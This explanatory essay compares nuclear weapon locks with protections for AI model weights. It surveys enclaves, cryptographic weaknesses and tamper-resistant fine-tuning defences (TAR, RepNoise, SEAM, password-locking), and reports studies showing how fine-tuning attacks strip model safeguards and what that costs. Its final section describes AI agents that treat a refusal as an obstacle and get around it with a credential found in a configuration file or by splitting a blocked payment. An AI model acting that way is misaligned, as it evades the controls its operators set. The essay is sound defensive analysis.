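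The developer also has to decide whose tries to count. A PAL's counter belonged to one weapon, so it counted every wrong entry no matter who made it. An online service usually counts by account, so an attacker with 200 accounts and five tries on each gets 1,000 tries. Counting across all accounts would solve this, but then one attacker could use up everyone's tries. For most services, slowing an account down after a run of refusals, or sending its requests to a second reviewer, would be better than erasing a key. Classifiers also refuse honest users, so five refusals are weak evidence for such a severe response.

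### If the hardware gives way

In 2025 researchers used physical attacks to break the protections of some chips with enclaves, which are sold as confidential-computing hardware. Vendors replied that they had not designed the products to resist such attacks.

The vendors' reply is a fair description of what they sell, but it is a problem for anyone relying on these products to stop a dishonest data center employee, who has physical access every day. Petrie and Aarne had noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* likewise warns that enclaves provide no isolation against attacks that exploit the physics of the device. It asks anyone who claims physical protection to state which attacks they tested, which they countered and which they left out. Sandia's blackhats worked for years without such a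 list because nobody had defined the threats.

Better enclosures would help, but the proponents do not claim that these would stop everyone. Petrie and Aarne think that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device of doing so is hard to estimate.

Tamper protection works much better for a large stock of chips than for a single secret that is present on all of them. Petrie designed his off-switch to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If a skilled team needs a week to defeat each chip, an attacker who wants 10,000 working chips faces 10,000 team-weeks of work, while an attacker who wants a model's weights has to defeat only one device that holds them.

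The more ambitious designs are also far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" and finds no functional prototypes. This may be slightly too harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but that does much less than a sealed enclosure that enforces rules. They wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that controls built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Even a start in April 2025 would have meant the end of 2028 at the earliest, so they put a lot of effort into parts that companies could add to existing machines.

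*The Open-Weight Paradox* is more optimistic and argues that companies can protect weights on current hardware without special governance chips. Both views can be right because they concern different attackers. Existing enclaves are a real obstacle to an intruder who has broken into a machine's software, but they are much weaker against someone who physically possesses the machine.

Security specialists seem to think the gap is worth closing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank areas of work. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was among the six areas they considered most cost-effective, which included cheaper measures such as sharing information about incidents and planning responses.

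### If the mathematics gives way

Even perfect hardware depends on the algorithms it runs. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company's researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so better programming cannot remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

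The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which chip designs are at risk. It does show why a hardware lock needs replaceable parts. Petrie's main design checks licences with an elliptic-curve signature, a kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The public key is part of the chip's permanent wiring, so nobody can load a wrong key, by accident or on purpose, or replace the key with a better one. If an attacker found a way to forge those signatures, every chip with that key would accept forged licences for the rest of its life, like a whole class of bombs sharing one code that no recoder could change.

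Petrie anticipates this and recommends putting several kinds of security block in each chip. Some should use post-quantum algorithms, and ideally some should use no cryptography. An attacker who can forge one kind of signature would still have to get past the other blocks. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, though this protects against a stolen key, not a broken algorithm.

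Choosing only the newest algorithm would not be safe either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that one of the company's models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model had also found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that many of these designs use to encrypt data. Neither attack affected systems in use, but a manufacturer that had hardwired HAWK into its chips would have had a serious problem.

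The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing new algorithms and can discard the weak ones. His optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once. His argument also applies better to software than to chips, which may stay in service for years after their designers choose an algorithm.

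Updatable hardware such as the guarantee processor is more adaptable, but it must check the signature on each update. If the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge updates. The device therefore needs a second signature algorithm before the first is broken, and should accept an update only if both signatures are valid.

Replacing keys also protects weights less than recoding protected weapons. Once a team had recoded a bomb, the old code no longer worked, but a new key for a model protects only the copies that the company encrypts with it. The weights may be safe under AES, but the company may have used an older public-key method to deliver the AES key to the enclave. A thief who recorded that delivery and copied the encrypted file can keep both until someone breaks the older method, and nothing the company later does to its own keys will make that copy unreadable.

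## The case that tamper responses fail once model weights can be copied

A company can let a machine erase its encryption keys because it keeps a backup somewhere else. A thief can keep backups too, which is the main reason to doubt that tamper responses will do for AI models what they do for weapons. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A bomb is one object. Ruining its critical parts removes the threat from that bomb, whoever has it.
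2. A model's weights are data. Anyone who can read them can copy them perfectly at almost no cost.
3. A tamper response acts on one copy, or on the machine that holds it. Every other copy still works.
4. A careful thief therefore makes a copy before trying anything that might set off the response.
5. So the response does not remove the threat, however reliably it works.

This argument holds only if the thief can read the copied weights. If the weights are encrypted, copies are useless without the key, so the tamper response only has to protect the key.

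Cryptographers ran into the same problem with one-time programs, which a person can run only once, on an input of their choice. One use is electronic cash, since nobody should be able to spend the same coin twice. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) explains that software alone can't enforce this limit, because the user can copy any program and run the copies. Even if the design relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, it also needs something like secure hardware or a second party who takes part in each run.

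*Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) credits the idea of one-time programs to Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, who used one-time memory devices to get around the problem that software can be copied. Each device holds two keys, releases the one the user picks and deletes the other. Later proposals use quantum states, which in general can't be copied, but trained models today are stored as ordinary files, so this protection doesn't apply to them.

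### Counters that a thief can rewind

A limit on wrong tries depends on a count that never goes down. Suppose a company ships a model with a program that asks for a four-digit code and deletes the model after five wrong entries. The limit is meant to keep a thief's chance of guessing the code to 1 in 2,000. But the program stores its count on the same disk as the model, so a thief who copies the disk first can restore the copy after every five guesses and try again. Trying all 10,000 codes this way takes at most 2,000 rounds, or less than six hours at ten seconds a round.

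Signing the count does not help, because a signature only shows that the company's program wrote the number, and the old number has a valid signature too. The weights can't store the count either, because running a model does not change them, no matter how many wrong passwords it receives.

The count therefore has to be somewhere the holder can't rewind it, such as a secure module or the company's own server. The module or server also has to supply something the model needs to run, such as the decryption key. If it only returns "yes" or "no", a thief can edit the program to run regardless of the result.

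Even a good counter has to record each try either before or after checking the code. If it records the try afterwards, someone can cut the power between the two steps and get a guess that isn't counted. If it records the try first, a crash between the steps uses up one of the rightful user's tries without checking the code. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) records first, even though a program meant to run once may then not run at all. With a limit of five tries, an honest user would lose one to such a crash, which seems acceptable.

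### Hosted, encrypted and open models

How much a tamper response achieves depends mostly on where the weights are. A company can host a model on its own computers and let customers send it requests. It can put encrypted weights on customers' hardware, with the key in a secure module. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Response | Hosted model | Encrypted weights on customers' hardware | Openly released weights |
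|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on wrong tries | Works, because the company keeps the count | Works if a secure module holds both the count and the key | None, because the holder can remove or rewind the counter |
| Halt or withdrawal by command | Stops all use through the service | Stops devices that need fresh permission to run | No effect on copies already downloaded |
| Erasing keys after tampering | Protects stored weights from an intruder | Protects the weights unless someone defeats a device first | No effect, because there is no key |
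| Destroying the chip | Costs the company one machine | Costs the customer one machine | The file runs on another machine |
| Resistance built into the weights | A fallback if someone steals them | A fallback if someone extracts them | The only one available |

Hosting a model gives its owner by far the most control over it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights of that model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can make an open model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but has no reliable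 way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

Hosting is inconvenient for users, who have to contact the owner every time they use the model. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) describes this trade-off between usability and exclusivity as inherent in ordinary computing. A hospital with an unreliable connection, or an army in the field, may want the model on its own machines.

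Keeping the weights encrypted on the customer's hardware is an attempt to get both. Casper and colleagues think that locking a model to particular secure hardware could help safety only in niche applications, and that the special equipment may be too expensive for smaller developers. But they were judging it as a stage on the way to open release, and a company that never intends to publish its weights has more reason to pay for the hardware.

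They also discuss two ways to let customers hold most of a model without being able to run it alone. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server and can cut off a customer by refusing to answer. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of the small models tested so far, and nobody knows how much of a large model the developer would have to hold back. The constant traffic between customer and server also slows the model down. The other way is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could prepare inputs for it. Current systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, at least ten thousand times fewer than a trillion-weight model has.

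Once a model's weights leak, the owner cannot restrict access to them again. Meta at first gave the weights of its Llama model only to people it had vetted, who had to accept its terms. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) recounts how somebody then put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. After such a leak, the only protection left is whatever is built into the weights.

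### Weights that resist retraining

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access controls can't apply to open weights, which anyone can obtain. Filters around the model don't help much either, because the user can delete them. Researchers have therefore tried to adjust the weights so that a model stays useful for ordinary work but is hard to adapt to harmful work.

People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and it often takes few steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights.

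Henderson and colleagues proposed the first self-destructing model. During training, their method simulates an adversary fine-tuning the model for the harmful task. It then measures how well the adversary does and changes the original weights so that the same attempt would go worse. After many rounds, the weights should be a bad starting point for the harmful task but still a good one for the permitted task.

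They tried this on a very small language model, BERT-tiny, with short professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify a person's profession but not their gender, and the researchers replaced the pronouns to make gender harder to guess. The simulated adversary could try 50 combinations of training settings and fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. It still did about as badly as with a model that had learned nothing, even though the defence was trained against attacks of only 16 steps. The model identified professions as well as before, but the researchers acknowledge that this comparison favoured the defence, because its training included the profession task.

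The method does less than its name suggests. No part of the file detects tampering, as active protection in a weapon does, and nothing happens to the file when tampering starts. An attacker who gets a bad result can delete it and start again from the original download.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a related method, called TAR, to a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. They aimed to remove expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons and to prevent attackers from restoring it. They attacked the model by fine-tuning it in up to 26 variations, usually for 500 steps, and tested its knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

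On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. Four other defences lowered the score at first, but the attacks raised it again to an average of between 61% and 66%. With TAR, the score after the attacks averaged 35.2%. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores were even closer to guessing, at 27.1% and 28.6%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did less well at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

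Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's published biology model five times each, with different random choices in the training. The original figures fell within the range of their results. But for each attack, the most successful of the five runs brought the score back above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

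They found much the same with RepNoise, a defence for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat that scrambles the model's internal response to harmful questions. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. In some of the repeated tests, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as one with no defence.

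These failures are closely related to the lack of a try counter. An average over many attacks is a reasonable measure of a lock that allows one attempt, but someone with a downloaded model can make as many attempts as they can pay for and keep the best result. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, 20 independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success.

Qi and colleagues also found that the model lost more of its normal ability than the first tests had indicated. With TAR, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, with the rate on one test rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. Most of these failures are what a weapon designer would call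 denial of authorized use.

### Models that break when somebody retrains them

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method, SEAM, that comes closer to a real self-destruct. It arranges the weights so that adjustments that improve the model at harmful tasks make it worse at everything else. Light fine-tuning should give an attacker little harmful ability, and heavy fine-tuning should leave a model that produces gibberish.

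The SEAM experiments mainly used Llama-2-7B. The attacks fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at several intensities. Before any attack, the model protected by SEAM averaged 50.8% on four general tests, only slightly below the unprotected model's 51.6%. After the heaviest attack, the protected model's average fell below 30%, which is about what guessing would achieve on some of the tests. The unprotected model became very harmful under heavy attack but kept its general ability.

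Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its general ability stayed above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. One did in another test, where the attacker used categories of harm that the defence had not trained on. Harmfulness reached 11.7% and general ability stayed at 49.7%. They say that future work should examine attackers who deliberately preserve the model's other abilities, and that nobody has shown whether SEAM works on very large models.

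A model wrecked by SEAM is reportedly extremely hard to restore. This would be the most important result for a bomb, because the thief has no other bomb. It matters much less for a file, because the attacker can return to the original and try a gentler approach. SEAM is still better than a defence that only slows the attacker, since each failed attempt uses computing time and yields nothing useful, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts the attacker can make.

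In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader and harsher test. They attacked 21 open models with nine kinds of tampering, gave the simulated attacker 40 tries for each combination, and kept the most harmful result. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. This rule should favour self-destruction as a defence, since an attack that wrecks the model doesn't count.

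The score for harmful answers runs from 0 to 1, and the best attack pushed every model above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before any attack the protected model got about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. The researchers also tested Self-Degraded Defense, which is also meant to make a model's answers worse if somebody retrains it for harm. On two 8-billion-weight models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the figure for no defence. They did not test SEAM, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from its developers' own experiments.

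An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, using less demanding kinds of tampering that don't change the weights. Harmful answers increased substantially. A safeguard against retraining can't respond if the attacker never retrains the model, just as a sensor on a weapon's cover can't detect a thief who gets in another way.

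### Passwords inside a model

Some developers have tried to build something like a PAL into a model's weights. They train the model to use certain abilities only when the request contains a password, and to refuse or perform badly otherwise. A company could then lock dangerous abilities, or sell advanced ones separately.

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) lists the weaknesses of password-locking. Customers can share the password, and attackers can guess it or extract it from the weights. Someone who holds the weights can also restore the locked ability by fine-tuning, without the password. A PAL interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs, whereas a password-locked model still contains the whole ability and has only been trained not to show it.

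With Locket, the company checks each customer's account instead of relying on a password. It then attaches small sets of extra weights, called adapters, that make the model refuse requests for features the customer has not paid for. The Locket paper (He et al.) reports that the model refused every request for a locked feature, that other features lost at most 7% of their performance, and that attempts to bypass the lock succeeded at most 5% of the time.

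These are good results for a hosted service, the only setting Locket is meant for. The adapters do the locking and the model underneath is complete, so a thief who stole only the underlying weights would have every feature unlocked.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable protection so far is filtering the training data, which is not a tamper response. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material about dangerous biology from the data, so the model never learned it. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, filtered models of about 7 billion weights resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with hundreds for TAR.

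Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper to draw on. The theory paper *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) makes the more general objection stated in its title.

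Filtering also can't give authorized users an ability that it denies to everyone else. A vaccine researcher with every permission and a terrorist get the same model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants some people to have that knowledge needs a second model, which must stay hosted or encrypted.

### What a delay is worth when nobody can recover the file

People who work on these defences mostly do not claim to prevent misuse. Henderson and colleagues wanted to raise the amount of computing, data and skill an attacker needs, ideally until training a new model from scratch would be easier. Qi and colleagues compare this to the way testers certify safes. A safe rated TL-15 should hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools, and buyers find the rating useful even though an expert will eventually open any such safe.

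The nuclear record seems to support this reply, since officials claim only that PALs delay unauthorized people. Demanding an unbreakable lock on a model would be unfair when even the locks on hydrogen bombs can be broken.

Delaying an attacker is useful for a stolen weapon because troops may retake it in time, but a published model cannot be retaken. Anyone with a copy can work on the file for a year without being noticed, and finding one holder does not stop the others.

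Only one person also has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can then post the altered file for everyone. Somebody who learns to bypass the lock on one bomb must still steal every other bomb and work on each in turn. If removing a model's safeguards costs $200 and 10,000 people want the altered model, they need to spend $200 in total rather than $2 million. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

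Present costs are also low. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The forum post estimates that the 10,000 steps *Deep Ignorance* withstood would cost about $200. Both figures are for small models and exclude the cost of the attacker's skill and data. The post argues that skill will matter less as AI agents get better at this kind of engineering. It also notes that nobody has published measurements of how resistance changes with a model's size, so large models could be much harder to alter, or easier.

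Prices are also falling. The post combines estimates for cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and calculates that costs fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year, though it treats this rate as uncertain. Over three years, that is a factor of about 74. To keep the cost above $10,000 for that long, a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to remove today, or about 3,700 times $200. If only hardware improves, at a factor of 1.4 a year, the figure is about $27,000, still well over 100 times $200. Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train a new model, so the cost of training sets an upper limit, which is falling too. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, cost about $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training an equivalent would cost about $135,000 after three years.

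A cost of $10,000 would also not stop the most dangerous people. According to the post, anyone who can afford to make and deliver a biological weapon can probably afford to fine-tune a model.

The delay would also affect some honest users. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) studies a way to rewrite weights so that the model behaves as before but takes more steps to retrain. The paper considers only a slowdown that applies to every kind of retraining, so a clinic adapting the model to its own medical notes would also need more steps.

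A delay can still be useful because it gives governments and companies time to repair software or prepare medical defences before a dangerous ability becomes common. It may also deter people who are curious but not committed. Tamper resistance can also help with accidents, since fine-tuning for innocent purposes often weakens a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence lowered average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against malicious attacks. Another defence, tuned for the purpose, cut harmfulness in one model from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack.

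These reasons support adding tamper resistance to a model that a developer has already decided to publish much more than they support publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. The comparison with nuclear locks does not strengthen the case for publishing, because those locks relied on guards who could recover the weapon.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better before a readable copy of the weights gets out. Suppose an intruder reaches a machine that holds encrypted weights, and its secure module would take an hour to defeat. If the company notices the break-in and cuts the machine off within ten minutes, the intruder leaves with an unreadable file. The module's delay gives the company's staff time to respond, as the lock on a stolen bomb gives troops time to recover it.

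## How often a lockout would stop the rightful user

A secure module that locks itself to stop an intruder can also lock out the company that owns it. People who favour tamper responses for AI expect this to be rare and expect a backup to fix it. The generals who resisted locks on nuclear weapons worried that even a rare failure might come on the day the weapons were needed. The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about how often lockouts would happen, which we can partly estimate.

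A lockout can stop the rightful user for four main reasons: honest mistakes, faulty sensors, lost keys, and an adversary who triggers it on purpose. Each needs its own estimate, because a change that nearly eliminates one can leave another as likely as before. For example, raising the limit on wrong tries from five to 50 greatly helps a user who mistypes the code but does little for one who has lost it.

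### Honest mistakes

Suppose a lock shuts after five wrong entries in a row, and an operator with the right code mistypes it 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 10 billion, which is low enough to ignore.

But errors often share a cause. If headquarters sends out the wrong code list, an operator can type perfectly and still fail five times. If one list in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of a lockout is about 1 in 10,000, a million times higher than in the first calculation, and allowing ten tries would not reduce it. Other units may have the same list, so they could all be locked out on the same morning. Checking the codes in advance helps, as the Army and Air Force could do with the code verifier for the B61. A check that catches 99 out of 100 wrong lists would reduce the risk to 1 in a million.

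Ordinary passwords fail in a similar way. In *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003), Alexander Brostoff and Angela Sasse analysed ten weeks of logins by 386 people on a system that did not limit tries in the usual way. About 10% of attempts failed. They predicted that allowing ten tries instead of three could cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%.

Brostoff gave fuller figures in his doctoral thesis, *Improving password system effectiveness* (2005). Among the University College London students he studied, 202 had failed logins but never needed a reminder, and 80 of these had between three and nine failures. Brostoff calculated that a three-try limit might have sent all 80 to the helpdesk, on top of the 87 requests the system actually produced. A ten-try limit would have sent none of them to the helpdesk. It would also have roughly tripled an attacker's chance of guessing a password,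 but he thought the risk would remain very small if people chose strong passwords, as most of these students did.

The figure of 80 is probably too high because Brostoff used each student's total failures. A student who mistyped a password once in each of three weeks looks the same as one who failed three times in a row, though only the second would have hit a limit on consecutive tries. He acknowledged that the totals lost some precision and warned against applying the results directly to office staff.

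In another of his studies, 37% of the errors were expired passwords, and a further 15% were other password-like entries. People who make this kind of mistake are likely to repeat it, because they think they have the right password. If a tenth of first tries failed, but the next try after any failure failed half the time, three failures in a row would happen about once in 40 logins, and ten in a row about once in 5,000. If errors were independent, the figures would be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 billion. A higher limit still helps, but much less than it would if errors were independent.

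Brostoff studied BT, the British telephone company, where helpdesk staff handled about 139,000 password resets in six months. He estimated that 60% of users would need help with a password in a typical year. Repeat offenders, as BT defined them, accounted for only 5.8% of resets, so training a few careless people would not have prevented most resets. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout*, a simulation of password use and attacks in an organisation, suggested that a limit of three may be too strict.

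The current US government guideline is much more lenient. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), generally allows up to 100 consecutive failures before an online service must disable the password or other credential, although agencies may set a lower limit. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. Someone who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, which is lower than the chance with five guesses at a four-digit code. The limit is ten for a PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device.

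NIST also advises services to clear the count after a successful login, so that an honest user's occasional mistakes don't add up. But an attacker who makes 99 guesses a day at an account whose owner logs in every morning never reaches the limit. After a year, the attacker has made about 36,000 guesses, which gives a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code. Brostoff describes a partial remedy suggested by the software security specialists Viega and McGraw, in which a second counter records all failures and triggers extra security checks at a total of, say, 50.

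Fingerprint and face readers reject rightful users more often than keypads do. NIST recommends keeping wrong rejections below 5%. At that rate, five wrong rejections in a row would happen about once in 3 million runs of five attempts if each were independent, but a cut on the finger can cause all five. NIST requires services to offer another way to log in, so a user with a cut finger can still get in.

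### False alarms from sensors

Petrie and Aarne set no target rate for false alarms from the tamper sensors on AI chips. Even if each chip gave only one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, a company with 10,000 protected chips should expect ten false alarms a year, because its chips together complete 10,000 years of operation every year.

The cost of those ten alarms depends almost entirely on what the response does:

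- If each alarm takes one chip out of service for a day while staff inspect and reset it, the company loses 240 chip-hours a year, out of nearly 88 million.
- If each alarm erases a key that all 10,000 chips need, and restoring the key from a backup takes four hours, the company loses 400,000 chip-hours, about 1,700 times as much.
- If there is no backup, the first false alarm ends the use of the model, and there is a 56% chance that it will happen within 30 days.

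To have a 99% chance of going a year without erasing the shared key by mistake, the company would need sensors with a thousandth as many false alarms, or one per million chip-years. It would be far easier to give each chip its own copy of the key and let an alarm erase only that copy.

Whether ten false alarms a year is acceptable depends on how often real attacks happen and how much each response costs, even with the same sensors. If someone attacks a chip once in ten years, and the sensors always notice, there will be 100 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm erases the shared key and costs $1 million in lost work, the false alarms cost $100 million per attack, so the response is worthwhile only if a successful theft would do more damage than that. If each alarm only requires inspecting and resetting one chip, at $1,000 each time, the false alarms cost $100,000 per attack, and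 the response is easy to justify.

The average also doesn't show whether the alarms occur separately or together. An average of ten a year could mean ten unrelated faults each year, which a few spare chips would cover. It could also mean one cooling failure every ten years that triggers alarms on 100 chips at once, since some of the proposed sensors respond to rapid changes in temperature. The company would have to plan for such a failure even if it had never happened.

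Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor to trip before the chip does anything drastic, because two unrelated faults in the same minute are very unlikely. But an intruder then only has to evade one kind of sensor, and an electrical surge could still trip both.

### Keys that people lose

In 2011 Stefan Thomas, a programmer, received 7,002 bitcoin for making an educational video. He kept the keys to them on an IronKey, a small encrypted drive, and lost the paper on which he had written its password. The drive allows ten guesses and then makes its contents permanently unreadable. By January 2021 Thomas had used eight, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gruber (2021). TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet* reported that the bitcoin were then worth about $260 million and that the drive's manufacturer had confirmed it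 could not help him. Five years later he still had two guesses left and the bitcoin were worth more than $620 million, according to Live Bitcoin News' *620m in bitcoin locked wallet down to two password tries* (2026).

The drive has worked as its designers intended, and a thief would have faced the same limit. Thomas lost access when he lost the paper, but the limit on guesses makes access much harder to regain. Without that limit, he could have had a computer try every variation on his usual passwords. One famous case doesn't show how often this happens, because newspapers don't report on people who recover their passwords after a few wrong guesses.

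Gruber also cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's remark that nobody loses shares this way. A shareholder who forgets a password can prove who they are to a broker, who restores their access. But the broker could be deceived or act dishonestly, and people who keep their own bitcoin keys often do so to avoid relying on someone in that role.

Even a group of specialists can lose a key as easily as one person can. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, held an online election from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill three director and four officer posts, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots so that reading them required key material from all three members of the election committee.

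On 21 November IACR (2025) announced that one of the three trustees had irretrievably lost their private key. The committee called it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had supplied their parts, but the result was technically impossible to obtain without the third. IACR voided the election and ran it again with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

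IACR had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome. But this also let any one trustee prevent a result, by accident or on purpose. IACR said it would in future require only two of the three parts and give trustees a clear written procedure to follow before and during the election. One lost key will then no longer prevent a result, but any two trustees will be able to decrypt the votes, as a reader of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out. IACR gave up some protection against dishonest trustees, which it had no reason to think it needed, to guard against another lost key.

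The case prompted cryptographers on a mailing list to discuss the eight zeros on Minuteman missiles. In an exchange with Bellovin, Jon Callas argued that availability was the essential quality of a nuclear launch system. An election can be repeated with a month's delay and some embarrassment, but a company that loses the only key to its encrypted weights may have to train the model again. In both cases nothing looks wrong until someone needs the key, so trustees have to practise using their keys while there is still time to replace one.

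### Lockouts that somebody causes on purpose

Someone can make wrong entries on purpose to lock out the rightful user. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of common software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-645*, last updated in October 2026, covers account lockouts that are too easy to trigger. The example it gives is eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user name. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could try to log in under that name three times with the wrong password. eBay would then lock the leading bidder out for a while, and the rival could place a higher bid that the leading bidder could not answer. MITRE does not date the episode. It rates the likelihood of attackers exploiting this weakness as high.

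Raising the limit on wrong tries makes accidental lockouts much rarer but barely helps against deliberate ones. To lock out 10,000 employees, a saboteur has to send 30,000 wrong passwords if the limit is three, or a million if it is NIST's limit of 100. A program sending 1,000 a second would take 30 seconds with the lower limit and about 17 minutes with the higher one.

An accidental lockout usually happens on an ordinary day, when the user can wait for the helpdesk. But a saboteur can also choose the timing, and lock the user out just before an auction closes, or while the security team is trying to log in to stop an intruder from copying files. General Power feared this kind of sabotage, in which enemies could turn missiles into duds.

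How often a lockout stops the rightful user depends heavily on who can reach the lock. To use up the tries on a bomb's PAL, a saboteur has to reach the bomb or its controls, and at that point they could probably damage the bomb directly, so the lockout adds little to the harm they can do. An AI company's login page may be open to the whole internet, which would let a stranger anywhere use up the tries by entering wrong passwords.

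The same comparison applies to tamper sensors. A dishonest data center technician can stop a machine by unplugging it, and staff can restart it in minutes. If opening the case erases the machine's key, the technician can cause a longer interruption with no more effort, and if opening it destroys the chip, the damage is permanent. Companies should be wary of any tamper response that lets a saboteur do much more damage than cutting a cable would, unless the theft it prevents would be worse.

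According to US rules for organisations that hold sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, most automatic lockouts are temporary because they could deny service to rightful users. The rules also allow a lock that only an administrator can release, or a delay before the next attempt.

### Agents that keep trying

AI agents could use up a limit on tries even if nobody intends harm. Much ordinary software already retries failed requests, because the cause is often a brief network fault. After someone changes their email password, their phone may keep sending the old one for hours. If the mail service counts every failure, the phone will lock its owner's account.

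Agents make this worse in two ways. First, companies run many copies. Suppose 200 copies of an agent share a credential that expired overnight, and each tries it three times. The service receives 600 failures within seconds, six times what NIST allows. This is the same problem as the wrong code list, except that no operator is present to become suspicious after the second failure.

The other is that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to finish its task. It might try a second credential that it finds in a configuration file, or split a blocked payment into smaller ones. A counter would register these attempts the same way as an attack. In some cases the lockout is then working properly, because the owner would probably want to stop an agent that keeps trying to get around refusals. It becomes a problem when it also stops the company's other agents, or the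 engineer who has come to investigate.

The simplest protection is to give each agent its own credential and counter, so a lockout stops only that agent. Services can also indicate clearly whether a failure is temporary or final, and developers can program agents to stop and ask a person after a final one.

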